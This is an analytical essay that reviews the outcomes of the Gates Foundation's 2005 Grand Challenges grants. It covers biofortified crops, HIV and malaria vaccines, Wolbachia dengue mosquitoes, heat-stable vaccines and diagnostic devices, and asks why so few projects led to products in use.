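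Much of the delay came from the plant itself. According to the Gates Foundation's *Development of Bananas with Optimized Bioavailable Micronutrients* (2016), each new version took 12 months to prepare for the field and another 10 to 18 months to bear fruit. A five-year grant allows time for two full rounds. In 2009 Dale's team planted 1,300 bananas in Queensland to test about 100 combinations of genes and the DNA switches that turn them on. A year later only 14 lines looked normal and had enough provitamin A. Cyclone Yasi destroyed a field trial in 2011 and set the work back by more than six months. The researchers did not work out how to raise the iron content until 2013.

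By 2015 the provitamin A bananas were in advanced field trials at Kawanda, near Kampala, and the researchers hoped to test a plant with both nutrients by about 2018. They expected to give the first plants to a few farmers around 2021 or 2022. Rob Horsch, whose programme at the foundation had taken over the funding, called the time frames "daunting".

It is unclear whether any Ugandan farmer has the banana now. Gates did not mention the banana when he discussed the nutrition challenge in his 2023 speech, which would have been an odd omission if farmers had already been growing it for a year or two.

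The cassava project was more ambitious. About 800 million people rely on cassava, a root. A consortium under Richard Sayre at Ohio State University wanted to lower its natural cyanide, raise its protein, iron, zinc and vitamins A and E, and make it resist new diseases. The foundation raised the grant from $7 million to $12 million. In 2010 Sayre said that the project was meeting its interim goals and would take another ten years, according to the Deccan Herald. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had slowed it by opposing field trials in Nigeria and Uganda. That period ended in 2020, and Gates did not mention cassava in 2023 either.

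### Vaccines against HIV and malaria

David Baltimore's project at Caltech was perhaps the most radical of the 44. He wanted to take stem cells from a person's bone marrow, use a virus to insert new genes into them, and return the cells to the body, where they would grow into immune cells that made antibodies against HIV. By 2007 his laboratory still could not get enough DNA into the virus. Even if it had, few clinics in rural Africa could have collected bone marrow. Viruses of that type also carry a risk of cancer.

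Other scientists were finding powerful antibodies in the blood of people with HIV. Alejandro Balazs, a young researcher who had just joined the laboratory, suggested a simpler approach, which was to put the gene for one of these antibodies into a harmless virus and inject the virus into muscle, so that the muscle would make the antibody. Baltimore was reluctant, but almost three years of the grant had passed without a usable vaccine and the foundation was asking for progress reports. According to the Gates Foundation's *Engineering Immunity Against HIV and Other Dangerous Pathogens* (2016), Baltimore disliked the milestones at first but later thought they had pushed him towards a product.

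In late 2009 and 2010 the new method protected mice with human-like immune systems against HIV, and a single injection kept antibody levels high for a year and a half. When the grant ran out, the NIH took over the funding, and the team planned a first human test for early 2016. Gary Nabel, who had led the NIH's vaccine centre, warned that a usable vaccine was probably years away even if the early trials went well. There is still no licensed HIV vaccine, and Gates left the project out of his 2023 review.

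The grant may also have made little difference to the idea. Philip Johnson at the University of Pennsylvania had been working on nearly the same method since 2002 and reported in 2009 that it protected monkeys. Baltimore's laboratory had not known about his work. Without the Gates money there would have been one such vaccine in development instead of two.

Stefan Kappe's team in Seattle, also with $13.9 million, tried to make a malaria vaccine from live parasites too weak to cause disease. Earlier researchers had protected volunteers with parasites weakened by radiation, but each volunteer needed more than a thousand mosquito bites. Kappe planned to remove genes the parasite needs to grow in the liver, where it multiplies before it enters the blood and makes people ill. In mice, parasites without two of these genes never left the liver, and the animals became immune.

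Six people tested the human version in 2010. After about five bites each, none had parasites in the blood. A month later they each took about 200 bites, the dose Kappe thought a vaccine would need, and one of the six became infected. The foundation did not give Kappe more money for the vaccine when the grant ended, according to its *A Protective Genetically Attenuated P. Falciparum Sporozoite Vaccine* (2016). Ashley Birkett, who ran a malaria vaccine programme at the non-profit PATH, said the trial had put a "black mark" on the work. Funders also had practical doubts, because scientists could breed the parasites only inside mosquitoes and had no way of giving them to people in one or two injections.

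Kappe thought this verdict was shortsighted. He believed the trial had shown that the method could work and that the parasite needed to be weakened further, so he removed a third gene and got funding from the US Department of Defense for another human trial. His interpretation seems reasonable for a first trial with five successes out of six, although one infection in six is far too many for a vaccine meant for healthy children.

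Researchers are still pursuing the approach. Murphy, Vaughan and colleagues (2022), including Kappe, published work on genetically engineered parasites as a vaccine platform. Sanaria, an American biotechnology company, has a project to manufacture a version with three genes missing, according to *Development, GMP manufacture, and quality control release*, an entry in MESA's database of malaria research. It also has a project to make a newer type, in which the parasite stops developing at a later stage in the liver. The purpose is expanded clinical trials, according to MESA's *A genetically modified Plasmodium falciparum sporozoite vaccine attenuated at the late-liver stage*, last updated in December 2025. These vaccines are still experimental twenty years after the grant.

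### Which later results belong to the programme?

Buchsbaum wrote that the foundation wanted interventions that would not have happened, or would have happened more slowly, without its investment. His colours don't measure this. Doing so would require knowing what the same scientists and their competitors would have done without the grant. Burt's account of the fruit flies is good evidence that one grant mattered, and Johnson's parallel vaccine is evidence that another mattered less.

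Gates gave the programme too much credit in 2023 when he said that its grantees had developed golden rice, a rice with added provitamin A. Scientists had started work on it in the early 1990s, and by 2005, when the programme made its first grants, they had already found the maize gene that raised provitamin A to useful levels. Dale took their work as the model for his banana. After the main invention, the programme paid for research on more nutritious rice, which may have helped golden rice's development.

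Rafi Ahmed's project at Emory University is harder to judge. He studied why T cells, immune cells that can kill infected cells, become "exhausted" during long infections with viruses such as HIV or hepatitis C. He discovered that exhausted T cells grow "inhibitory receptors" on their surface, which act as brakes. T cells also attack tumours, so by 2010 the drug companies Genentech and Bristol-Myers Squibb and the NIH were offering him money. The Deccan Herald reported that the Gates grant was ending because so many others wanted to fund his work.

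Drugs that release these brakes are now a standard treatment for several cancers. Many laboratories contributed to them, some from the 1990s onwards, and it is difficult to say how much Ahmed's grant helped. He said that without Gates "we wouldn't have been able to put together the team we did". But the grant was for chronic infections, and the idea has not yet produced a standard treatment for those. A funder could reasonably call the project a scientific success that mostly benefited a different group of patients.

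Adrian Hill's grant is the one most likely to get credit it has not earned. Hill, who worked at Oxford, wanted a malaria vaccine that would prompt T cells to destroy infected liver cells. An earlier version had produced T cells in almost 300 Gambian volunteers but had not protected them. According to the Gates Foundation's *Enhancing the Immunogenicity and Efficacy of Vectored Vaccines* (2016), the programme's $10 million came on top of about $20 million from other funders. The grant paid for laboratory tests of more than 70 adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen a vaccine's effect, and two approaches worked well.

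Another large improvement came from Okairos, a Swiss-based company that had independently found a way to use a chimpanzee virus to carry vaccine genes into the body. Using that virus raised the T-cell count from about 400 to more than 2,000 per millilitre of blood. The combined vaccine fully protected 3 of 14 volunteers, and in a trial with 121 Kenyan men it cut the risk of infection by 67 percent. Other funders paid for the human trials, so even this vaccine was only partly a product of the programme.

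In 2021 Hill's group reported high efficacy for R21, a different malaria vaccine, and Oxford scientists used a chimpanzee virus in their Covid-19 vaccine. The 2005 grant may well have helped to build up the laboratory, but that is a guess. On present evidence, neither vaccine should be counted among the programme's successes. The foundation wrote its account of the grant before either result, and when Gates praised Covid-19 vaccines in 2023 for saving 20 million lives, he did not connect them to the programme.

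### Where the projects stand in 2026

| Project | Stage around 2014 | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue mosquitoes with Wolbachia (O'Neill) | Field trials | In use |
| Gene drive against malaria mosquitoes (Burt) | Laboratory cages | No gene-drive release; Burkina Faso ended all work there in 2025 |
| Drugs for latent tuberculosis (Young) | No drug, but a new view of the disease | No drug from the project; other teams use its findings |
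| Vitamin A banana (Dale and Tushemereirwe) | Field trials | Release to farmers was due in 2021 or 2022; not confirmed |
| Improved cassava (Sayre) | In development, with completion expected around 2020 | Release to farmers not confirmed |
| HIV antibodies made in muscle (Baltimore) | Protected mice | No licensed vaccine |
| Weakened-parasite malaria vaccine (Kappe) | Third gene removed after a setback in 2010 | Successor vaccines still experimental |
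| Exhausted T cells (Ahmed) | Companies and the NIH interested since 2010 | Related cancer drugs in use; the grant's share in them is unclear |
| T-cell malaria vaccine (Hill) | Human trials | No product in use that can be traced to the grant |

Of the 44 projects, only the dengue project is known to have led to a product in use, so the share is still about 2 percent, as it was in late 2019. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because little is public about many of the 30 projects that the foundation left out of its retrospective. Counting golden rice, as Gates would, brings the total to two projects, or just under 5 percent.

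A fairer calculation might leave out the thirteen grants for creating new vaccines, since much of that money was for knowledge rather than products. That would raise the share of projects with a product in use from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

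## Why did the most successful project take more than twenty years?

Scott O'Neill's dengue mosquitoes are now in use in 15 countries, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has not yet recommended them. The WHO plans to convene an expert group in early 2027 and could issue a recommendation late that year, more than 22 years after the grant. The longest delay, about ten years, was between the first mosquito releases and the first randomised evidence that they reduced dengue cases.

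### How the bacterium spreads

Wolbachia lives inside the cells of more than 60 percent of insect species, but not naturally in *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that carries dengue. An infected female passes it to her young through her eggs. According to *From Incriminating Stegomyia fasciata to Releasing Wolbachia pipientis*, a history of Australian dengue research, she also has an advantage because she can breed with any male, while an uninfected female that mates with an infected male has no offspring. Biologists call this cytoplasmic incompatibility.

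A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that a share *p* of the mosquitoes carry Wolbachia, that they mate at random, and that carriers leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring because the bacterium harms them. Carriers then contribute *p*(1 − *s*) to the next generation. Uninfected females breed only with uninfected males, so they contribute (1 − *p*)². The new share of carriers is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)²]

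which is larger than *p* only if *p* is greater than *s*. If the bacterium is harmless and 30 percent of mosquitoes start with it, the share rises to 38 percent in one generation and 98 percent in five. If it costs carriers 40 percent of their offspring, the same 30 percent falls to 27 percent in one generation and goes on falling. Anyone releasing mosquitoes therefore has to get the share above a threshold, and the threshold is higher for a more harmful strain.

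### Before the grant

O'Neill had the first version of the idea as a graduate student in Brisbane, according to Global Grand Challenges' *Modifying Mosquito Population Age Structure to Eliminate Dengue Transmission* (2016). He wanted to engineer Wolbachia to carry antibodies against viruses and then let it spread through mosquitoes. In 1990 he moved to the University of Illinois, where he and his colleagues became the first to move the bacterium between species. They injected it from one species of fruit fly into the embryos of another, and it passed to later generations. By 1994 his laboratory at Yale had put a strain from a mosquito into a fruit fly, but could not get any strain into a mosquito that carries dengue. "For the longest time nothing worked," O'Neill recalled, and several times he was ready to give up.

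In 1997 the geneticist Seymour Benzer described a strain he called "popcorn", which destroyed the tissues of fruit flies and killed them early. O'Neill realised that he might not need to engineer anything. After a mosquito bites someone with dengue, the virus takes time to develop and reach the insect's salivary glands, so only fairly old mosquitoes can infect people. A bacterium that killed mosquitoes young would prevent most transmission.

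He moved back to Queensland in 2001, hoping that the Australian government would support the work because dengue was common in the country's tropical north. In late 2003 he was still looking for enough money, although he had had a plausible plan for about six years. Lack of money had therefore delayed him, as well as failed experiments. He said that nobody but the Gates Foundation would have trusted his team with so much money on so little proof.

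### Ten thousand embryos

Grand Challenges in Global Health offered O'Neill $6.7 million. In its list of projects, it promised only that his team would test the method on controlled mosquito populations in the laboratory. The University of Queensland's *UQ leads $10m study to fight dengue* (2005), which gives the grant in Australian dollars, describes a more ambitious five-year project. It quotes O'Neill as saying that the strategy could "eliminate dengue virus transmission from large regional areas", although he did not say when.

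First the team had to get the popcorn strain into the right mosquito. Connor McMeniman, a graduate student, spent hours a day at a microscope, using hair-thin needles to try to put the bacterium into the right spot in each embryo. He injected 10,000 embryos over two years. By 2008 the laboratory had mosquitoes that passed the strain to their offspring and lived for 27 days instead of 61. In about three years, the team had done what the grant described.

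Meanwhile the laboratory had infected fruit flies with a virus that normally kills them within days. Flies with the popcorn strain lived twice as long, and the researchers could find no trace of the virus in them. In late 2008 they found that the bacterium also stopped dengue virus from multiplying in mosquitoes. O'Neill called the finding "totally unexpected." It was not in the research plan, but it gave him the virus-blocking bacterium he had wanted to build as a student.

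Biologists still do not fully understand how the bacterium blocks the virus. It may prime the mosquito's immune system, compete with the virus for materials inside the cell, or change how the cell moves cholesterol. If several of these mechanisms work together, it may be harder for the virus to evolve resistance.

### Permission to release mosquitoes

O'Neill now wanted to release the mosquitoes in towns near Cairns, in northern Queensland, where they would bite residents. No Australian approval procedure quite fitted. The rules for introducing a new species dealt mainly with environmental harm and had usually applied to insects that eat plants or other insects. In *What Makes Community Engagement Effective?*, Kolopack, Parsons and Lavery (2015) interviewed 24 people who had worked on the trials or had a stake in them. They concluded that the team might have been able to use the gap in the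 rules to proceed with little scrutiny, but had instead asked the regulators to work out a suitable procedure. The authority that approves pesticides and animal medicines eventually regulated the mosquitoes as a veterinary chemical product.

The project also commissioned an independent risk assessment from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One analyst told Kolopack and colleagues that a brainstorming exercise had produced "well over 100 potential hazards", including political and economic ones. CSIRO worked on the assessment for ten months in 2009. It estimated the likelihood of 50 types of hazard over the next 30 years and judged the risks negligible.

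The team told residents that it would not go ahead without enough local support. It surveyed them by telephone, ran stalls at a county fair and in a shopping mall, and met every month with a group of residents and business owners. It also needed property owners' permission to release mosquitoes on their land. Queenslanders remembered the cane toad, which an earlier generation had imported to eat beetles in the sugar-cane fields and which had become a pest. While the team was planning its releases, critics were attacking a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Cayman Islands for failing to involve the public.

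Consent and regulation took up only part of the little over two years between the discovery of virus blocking and the first release. The scientists were also preparing a gentler strain of Wolbachia, called wMel, and did not test whether it would spread in a large greenhouse until late 2010. Even with instant approval, they could hardly have started releases much before then.

### Two strains in the field

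In January 2011 the team began releasing mosquitoes with wMel in Yorkeys Knob and Gordonvale, two small towns near Cairns. This strain blocks dengue less strongly than popcorn does, but it hardly harms the mosquito. Within weeks, 20 percent of the eggs that field workers collected from yards carried it. By April the figure was 90 percent, and in September, after the dry season, 98 percent of mosquitoes of the species that spreads dengue had the bacterium.

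The life-shortening strain did much worse. *Field evaluation of the establishment potential of wmelpop Wolbachia* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes releases in two other communities near Cairns from January 2012 and on a Vietnamese island from April 2013. On the island, 47 paid residents visited about 850 houses twice a week for three months to remove mosquito larvae, then set out mosquito pupae every week for 23 weeks. The strain spread at all three sites during the releases but declined after they stopped.

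The main problem was that eggs carrying the popcorn strain hatched poorly after lying dry for a while. Nguyen and colleagues put the threshold for this strain at around 40 percent in the wet season and perhaps as high as 80 or 90 percent in the dry season. Health workers would have had to keep releasing mosquitoes indefinitely.

The plan that won the grant would therefore have failed as a lasting way to control dengue, even though every laboratory step had succeeded. Its failure caused little delay, because the scientists had already established wMel in two towns. If they had tried wMel only after popcorn failed, they might have lost two or three years.

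### Did fewer people get dengue?

Cairns was a convenient place to show that the bacterium would spread, but the city had relatively few locally acquired dengue cases, which made the effect on people hard to measure. Case notifications there fell by 96 percent, according to *Wolbachia-Virus interactions and arbovirus control through population replacement in mosquitoes*, a review article. The team still needed a place with a lot of dengue for a convincing trial, and had to start again there with new permissions and local mosquitoes.

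It chose Yogyakarta, in Indonesia, and began with a pilot. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers released mosquitoes in an area with 65,000 people and compared it with an untreated area across the city. Over the next two years the treated area had 26 hospitalised dengue cases per 100,000 people a year and the untreated area had 79, according to *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*. But the researchers had picked the two areas themselves, and the comparison rested on only 87 cases.

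The randomised trial removed most of this doubt. Utarini, Indriani and colleagues divided a part of the city with about 312,000 inhabitants into 24 areas and randomly chose 12 for mosquito releases (*Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, 2021). They put out mosquito eggs from March to December 2017. From January 2018 they tested patients aged 3 to 45 who came to local clinics with a fever, and compared where those with and without dengue lived. Of the 2,905 fever patients from treated areas, 67 (2.3 percent) had dengue, compared with 318 of the 3,401 from untreated areas (9.4 percent).

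This is 77 percent fewer dengue cases (95 percent confidence interval, 65 to 85 percent). Hospital cases fell by 86 percent, from 102 to 13. O'Neill and several colleagues from his organisation were among the authors, but independent statisticians analysed the data. Some of the bacteria also spread into the untreated areas, which would normally make an effect look smaller than it is.

The trial took three years from the first release to the last patient, and the results appeared in a journal 15 months after that. Much of this time was hard to avoid, because the bacterium first had to establish itself in all 12 areas and the researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. They wanted 400 dengue cases and had 385 when Covid-19 stopped the trial in March 2020.

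The evidence from Niterói, a Brazilian city near Rio de Janeiro, is observational. *Effectiveness of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments in reducing the incidence of dengue* (Pinto, Riback and colleagues, 2021) estimated a 69 percent reduction. *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases* shows a larger drop over a longer period, from an average of 913 reported dengue cases per 100,000 people a year in the decade before the releases to 91 in the five years after they covered the whole urban area.

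That tenfold fall probably overstates the effect. Before the releases, the yearly rate had ranged from 75 to 2,396 cases per 100,000, so a few years of low rates are weak evidence. The later period also included the pandemic, when people travelled less and may have avoided clinics. A better test is 2024, when Brazil had an exceptionally severe epidemic. Niterói still reported 1,820 cases that year, but its rate of roughly 380 per 100,000 was well under half its average before the releases.

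The second randomised trial, EVITA, took place in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The researchers defined an area around each of 58 primary schools and randomly chose half of these areas for mosquito releases, which ran from January 2021 to May 2022. They took regular blood samples from more than 5,700 schoolchildren, whether or not they felt ill, because doctors often miss mild infections, according to ABC News' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026).

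The team presented its results in November 2026. *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (Davis, 2026) reports that about 4 percent of tests were positive in the treated areas and 14 percent in the others. The mosquitoes were 68.5 percent effective against dengue and 73.3 percent effective against chikungunya, another virus that *Aedes aegypti* carries. The 77 percent figure from Yogyakarta is for dengue illness and the 68.5 percent figure from Belo Horizonte is for infection, so the gap does not mean that the method worked less well in Brazil. Albert Ko of Yale, one of the trial's leaders, warned that the method would not be "a magic bullet", because transmission continues and outbreaks remain possible.

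### From trial to routine use

O'Neill's project, which began with a graduate student injecting embryos, is now a non-profit organisation called the World Mosquito Program. According to the organisation's *Impact*, by January 2026 it had released mosquitoes in areas with more than 16.1 million people. That is less than 1 percent of the 2.5 billion people at risk of dengue.

Some governments did not wait for WHO. Brazil's health regulator approved the method in 2022, and the health ministry later made it part of national dengue control. A factory in the southern city of Curitiba can now produce more than 100 million mosquito eggs a week, compared with 10 to 15 million before it was expanded, according to Wellcome's *World Mosquito Program*. The Brazilian operation plans to cover nearly half the country within ten years. William Garrood of Wellcome, which has paid for much of the expansion,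 said that moving from small pilots to a national programme takes long-term funding, reliable logistics and trained staff.

Poorer countries may have to wait longer, because many of them, and the donors who pay for their health programmes, look to WHO before they buy a new product. WHO advisers who met in December 2020 to assess new ways of controlling insects concluded that Wolbachia mosquitoes had public health value against dengue. That was not a recommendation, but Ko thinks the two randomised trials together could now lead to WHO approval and worldwide use. He also worries about cost. He told Davis that "the world is not Singapore," which plans to spend $500 million on controlling dengue with Wolbachia.

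### How much of the time came after the science worked?

The table shows the time elapsed since June 2005, when the programme announced the grant, and since late 2008, when the team found that the bacterium blocks dengue.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the grant | Years since the discovery of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes in the laboratory block dengue | Late 2008 | 3.5 | 0 |
| First release in the wild | January 2011 | 5.5 | 2 |
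| First release in a randomised trial | March 2017 | 12 | 8 |
| Yogyakarta results published | June 2021 | 16 | 12.5 |
| EVITA results presented | November 2026 | 21.5 | 18 |
| Possible WHO recommendation | Late 2027 | 22.5 | 19 |

By this count, 19 of the 22.5 years, or about 85 percent, came after the central discovery. If one dates the science's success to 2011, when wMel had spread through wild mosquitoes, the share is still about three-quarters.

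Some of these years look avoidable. The team released its first mosquitoes in 2011 but did not start a randomised trial until 2017. An impatient funder might have begun one a few years earlier, but would have risked choosing the wrong strain, because the popcorn strain did not fail in Vietnam until after the 2013 releases. EVITA's releases also began almost four years after those in Yogyakarta. If the two trials had run side by side, the second result might have come around 2023, but that would have meant committing another large city before anybody had good evidence that the method prevented disease.

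The project also received funding for longer than most of the 44. The foundation extended O'Neill's grant and paid for the greenhouse, Wellcome joined later, and the Tahija Foundation, an Indonesian charity, financed the Yogyakarta trial. If the money had stopped after five years, as it did for many other grantees, the project would have ended with a laboratory discovery, just before its first release.

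Measured from O'Neill's first idea, before 1990, the project will have taken almost 40 years by late 2027, and about half of that time passed before he knew that Wolbachia could block dengue. The programme began supporting him near the end of that first half, when he already had a plan and mainly lacked the money to try it. Counting only the programme's 3.5 years of laboratory work therefore makes the science look much faster than it was.

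## Why did vaccines that worked in the laboratory go unused, and what did the foundation change?

Unlike O'Neill, most of the teams that set out to make vaccines that didn't need refrigeration or needles lost their funding after the first five years, even when they had made what they were funded to make. The programme had put about $50 million into eight such projects.

### A measles powder and a tetanus spore

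Robert Sievers had the largest of these grants, $20 million over five years. Ordinary measles vaccine reaches a clinic as a freeze-dried pellet, which a health worker mixes with liquid and injects. The mixture must stay on ice and lasts only a few hours, so staff throw away about 40 percent of it when too few children turn up, according to the Gates Foundation's *Needle-Free Delivery of Stable, Respirable Powder Vaccine* (2016). Sievers, an expert on aerosols, wanted a powder fine enough to inhale, which would need no needle or mixing.

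Sievers's team added sugars to liquid vaccine to protect the virus, then forced carbon dioxide into it under high pressure. When the pressure was released, the gas bubbled as it does in an opened fizzy drink and broke the liquid into tiny droplets, which nitrogen dried into particles about the size of a red blood cell. The Deccan Herald reported in 2010 that the first sugar did not work, and neither did an early inhaler based on a goose call. The final inhaler was a rubber bulb that burst a small pack of powder and blew the contents into a face mask. Sievers expected it to cost about 27 cents a dose, including the vaccine, which would meet the programme's condition that it cost no more than an injection.

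One dose protected monkeys that the researchers exposed to measles more than a year later. A trial in 60 adults in Pune, India, found the powder safe, but the results were not ready until late 2013, three years after the team first applied to the Indian authorities. In late 2009, Michael Gottlieb, who managed the grant, had already told Sievers that the foundation would not pay for trials of whether the vaccine worked in people. The Serum Institute of India, which had supplied the vaccine, had no plans to pay for them either, and the American company Becton-Dickinson stopped work on a second inhaler. Sievers estimated that the next trials would cost $3 million or more, less than a sixth of what the programme had already spent, though bringing the vaccine to market would have cost still more.

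Abraham Sonenshein's team at Tufts got less far with its work on vaccines in heat-resistant bacterial spores. The team engineered the bacterium to make a fragment of the tetanus toxin. Mice that received three doses through the nose survived twice the amount of toxin that normally kills every mouse, and freeze-dried batches still worked after a year at 45°C. The grant also supported a version against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, according to Tufts Now's *New Low-Cost Method to Deliver Vaccine Shows Promise* (2010).

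In 2005 Sonenshein predicted that the first human trial could be under way in five years (Tufts Journal's *Global docs*). The grant ended before he could start a trial or add the diphtheria and whooping cough vaccines that children usually get in the same injection as the tetanus vaccine. By then he was thinking of switching to vaccines for cows and pigs.

### The last vaccine in the refrigerator

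The foundation stopped because a clinic that stocks a dozen vaccines still needs a refrigerator even if one of them no longer has to be kept cold. The Deccan Herald gave this argument in 2010 and added that donors had already put billions of dollars into distributing the existing vaccines, including hundreds of millions from the foundation.

A foundation programme officer later estimated how much poorer countries would save each year if vaccines no longer needed protection from heat. His presentation, *Achieving the full health impact of vaccines* (Rao, 2014), compared making every routine vaccine heat-stable with making only two of them heat-stable, rotavirus and injected polio.

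| Source of the saving | All routine vaccines ($ million a year) | Two vaccines ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment at health posts | 92 | 6–8 |
| Cooling equipment at higher levels | 15 | about 1 |
| Less wasted vaccine | 16–42 | 5–15 |
| Total | 122–149 | 12–24 |

Most of the difference is in the first row. Each heat-stable vaccine lets a health post buy a slightly smaller refrigerator, but the post still needs one until all its vaccines are heat-stable. Rao also pointed out that if posts without refrigerators stocked only the one or two stable vaccines, parents might have to visit several places to get a child the full set.

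He estimated that research for six vaccines, each from two manufacturers, would cost $400 million to $600 million and take ten years or more, with a very high risk of failure. On those figures, the savings would repay the research in roughly three to five years, before counting higher manufacturing costs, but only if nearly all the products succeeded. If each of the six vaccines had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six would be only 26 percent.

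Rao estimated that the vaccines would also have to stay stable for more than two months before most health posts could give up their refrigerators, and for more than a year before the whole supply chain could do without cooling. By contrast, equipping about 130,000 more clinics with refrigerators would cost $35 million to $60 million a year and could start almost at once.

The foundation's staff published their analysis the following year in *Evaluating the value proposition for improving vaccine thermostability to increase vaccine impact* (Karp, Lans and colleagues, 2015). In a summary for a wider audience, Devex's *Cautious optimism*, the team wrote that people had thought of heat-stable vaccines as "a no-brainer" and that "our results surprised us." After years of investment, no product had reached the market.

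Estimating the costs took a model, but anyone who knew in 2003 that clinics stock more than one vaccine could have made the basic argument without one. The programme's board included many such people. The wording of the challenge even allowed for the argument, since Grand Challenges in Global Health had asked for general methods that would stabilise any vaccine. A method that worked for every vaccine could have let clinics store them all without refrigeration.

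The grants could not deliver that. Each of the three refrigeration projects began with a few vaccines, and Grand Challenges in Global Health described the rest as possible later uses. A new way of stabilising vaccines reaches clinics as a series of new products, each of which may need its own trials, approval and production line. A company that already sells the refrigerated version has little reason to pay for this.

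Buchsbaum conceded this in 2014, writing that the call had "focused only on the scientific barriers" and had not taken enough account of the regulatory and commercial ones. He said of Sievers, "Bob has done everything right" (Gates Foundation), but he did not think that technical success in a bet made in 2005 was enough to justify the larger cost of clinical development.

This explanation fits Sievers better than Sonenshein. Sonenshein had results only in mice and was behind his own timetable, so asking a better question would not have got his vaccine into human trials by 2010.

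The refrigerator argument applies to clinics that give the full range of vaccines, and is much weaker for campaigns in which teams carry a single vaccine from place to place. The best example is the campaign against rinderpest, a deadly cattle plague. A vaccine had existed since the 1960s, but control failed largely because the vaccine spoiled. A more heat-stable version arrived in the early 1990s, and in 2011 the United Nations declared the disease eradicated, according to Tufts University's *Spore Vaccine for Rotavirus*. Tufts was promoting its own heat-stable vaccine, but the example is still a good one. One stable vaccine was enough because the vaccinators did not need a refrigerator for anything else.

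Health services also give measles vaccine in campaigns, and Rao's savings did not include the other advantages of Sievers's powder. In Syria in 2014, fifteen children died because vaccinators had mixed measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of sterile water. An inhaled powder would make that mistake impossible. But the powder was still untested in children, and the ordinary injection was working well, with measles deaths worldwide falling from 562,000 in 2000 to 122,000 in 2012. Ending the work on heat-stable routine vaccines looks right on the foundation's figures, but refusing Sievers another $3 million was a closer decision.

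### Heat-tolerant vaccines and patches in 2026

No vaccine can yet be stored across the full range of outdoor temperatures, according to *Advancing heat-stable vaccines* (2026), a report from Gavi, the partnership that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. But vaccines against typhoid, meningitis and human papillomavirus (HPV, which causes cervical cancer) are approved for use in a controlled temperature chain. This means health workers may keep them at up to 40°C for at least three days just before use, so they can carry them to villages without packing them in ice.

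Vaccination campaigns are a natural place to use vaccines without constant refrigeration. *How the use of vaccines outside the cold chain*, a review of such experiences, describes a 2014 meningitis campaign in Togo in which two districts did this while two others kept their vaccine cold throughout.

There is no sign that these vaccines came out of the 2005 grants. Some of the progress probably came from testing how much heat existing vaccines could already stand and changing their labels, which is much cheaper than inventing a new stabiliser. The foundation's own analysts made this their first recommendation in 2015.

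A stable vaccine can pass its trials and still not be widely adopted. A newer freeze-dried rotavirus vaccine keeps for up to 30 days at 25°C, and more than 3,600 children received it in a trial in Niger, but few countries took it up. Health workers had to mix it with liquid and use it within six hours, while the rival vaccines came ready to use. Many of the places that might have wanted it are also hotter than 25°C, so health workers there would still have had to cool it.

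There is demand for heat-stable vaccines, but it depends on their price and how much extra work they involve. Kristensen, Lorenson and colleagues (2016), in *Can thermostable vaccines help address cold-chain challenges?*, interviewed 158 immunisation staff in six countries and found that most of those involved in buying vaccines would pay slightly more for better stability. Gavi and its partners later asked experts in 33 countries about specific trade-offs. They found that 73 percent would accept a freeze-dried vaccine to avoid ultra-cold freezers, but only 56 percent would accept freeze-drying for a vaccine that can already be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, in order to get a month of heat tolerance instead of two weeks or less. According to Joi (2026), in *The pain of the cold chain*, the experts mostly wanted a liquid vaccine that can be kept in a normal refrigerator and arrives with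 a year of shelf life left, whereas the goal in 2003 was vaccines that need no refrigeration.

Research on refrigerator-free vaccines continues. In August 2026, one had just passed its first human trial (Gavi's *Fridge-free vaccine passes first human trial, raising hopes for the hardest-to-reach*), roughly the stage Sievers's powder was at in 2014.

The most promising way to avoid needles is now a patch covered in tiny projections that carry vaccine into the skin. Micron Biomedical, a company in Atlanta, tested a measles and rubella patch in adults, toddlers and infants in The Gambia. Among the infants, 93 percent of those given the patch and 90 percent of those given an injection developed antibodies against measles, and everyone in both groups developed antibodies against rubella, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Micron touts positive data from needle-free measles and rubella study*.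 The Gates Foundation paid for the trial (Lab Manager's *Microarray Patches Safe and Effective for Vaccinating Children, Trial Shows*).

The patch is only weakly linked to the programme, so it is hard to count as a late success. The original call did mention delivery through the skin (Gates Foundation's *Develop Needle-Free Delivery Systems*), but all five needle-free grants were for vaccines that enter through the nose, lungs or gut. Researchers at Georgia Tech had been developing microneedles since the mid-1990s, and had support from the NIH. The foundation helped the technology later, with money from outside the programme.

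Patches are not in routine use either. In 2024, Zehrung, Innis and colleagues were still proposing how to run the large trials that come before approval (*Measles–Rubella Microarray Patches Phase III Clinical Trial Framework*). In February 2026, three companies announced that the European Union had chosen them to develop influenza patches, with up to €12.9 million in support (BioInsights' *Industry Insights*).

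### The laboratory in a box

The same problem came up in diagnostics. Paul Yager of the University of Washington led a $15 million project to build a hand-held device that would test one blood sample for a range of diseases. The journalist Shetty reported that the aim in 2005 was an answer in ten minutes. By 2010 the plan was to split a drop of blood into a dozen parts and test for malaria, typhoid, dengue, measles and other infections within half an hour. The foundation did not renew the grant.

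The foundation tried again with a separate call for diagnostic tools in 2009. By October 2014, five partnerships between public bodies and companies were working on such a machine, and several had working prototypes. Gates wrote then that the foundation still did not know how large the problem was or how much good a solution would do. A fast diagnosis may not help a patient whose clinic lacks the right drug. No one knew whether the machine could be cheap enough for poor countries, or whether its benefits would justify development costs that might reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

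To support the machine, Gates cited studies from Tanzania and Nigeria in which wrong diagnoses accounted for a quarter of preventable child deaths. A better test could prevent at most that share, because it would help only when staff had the right treatment and gave it in time. Gates expected an answer to these questions by the middle of 2015, but it is unclear what the answer was.

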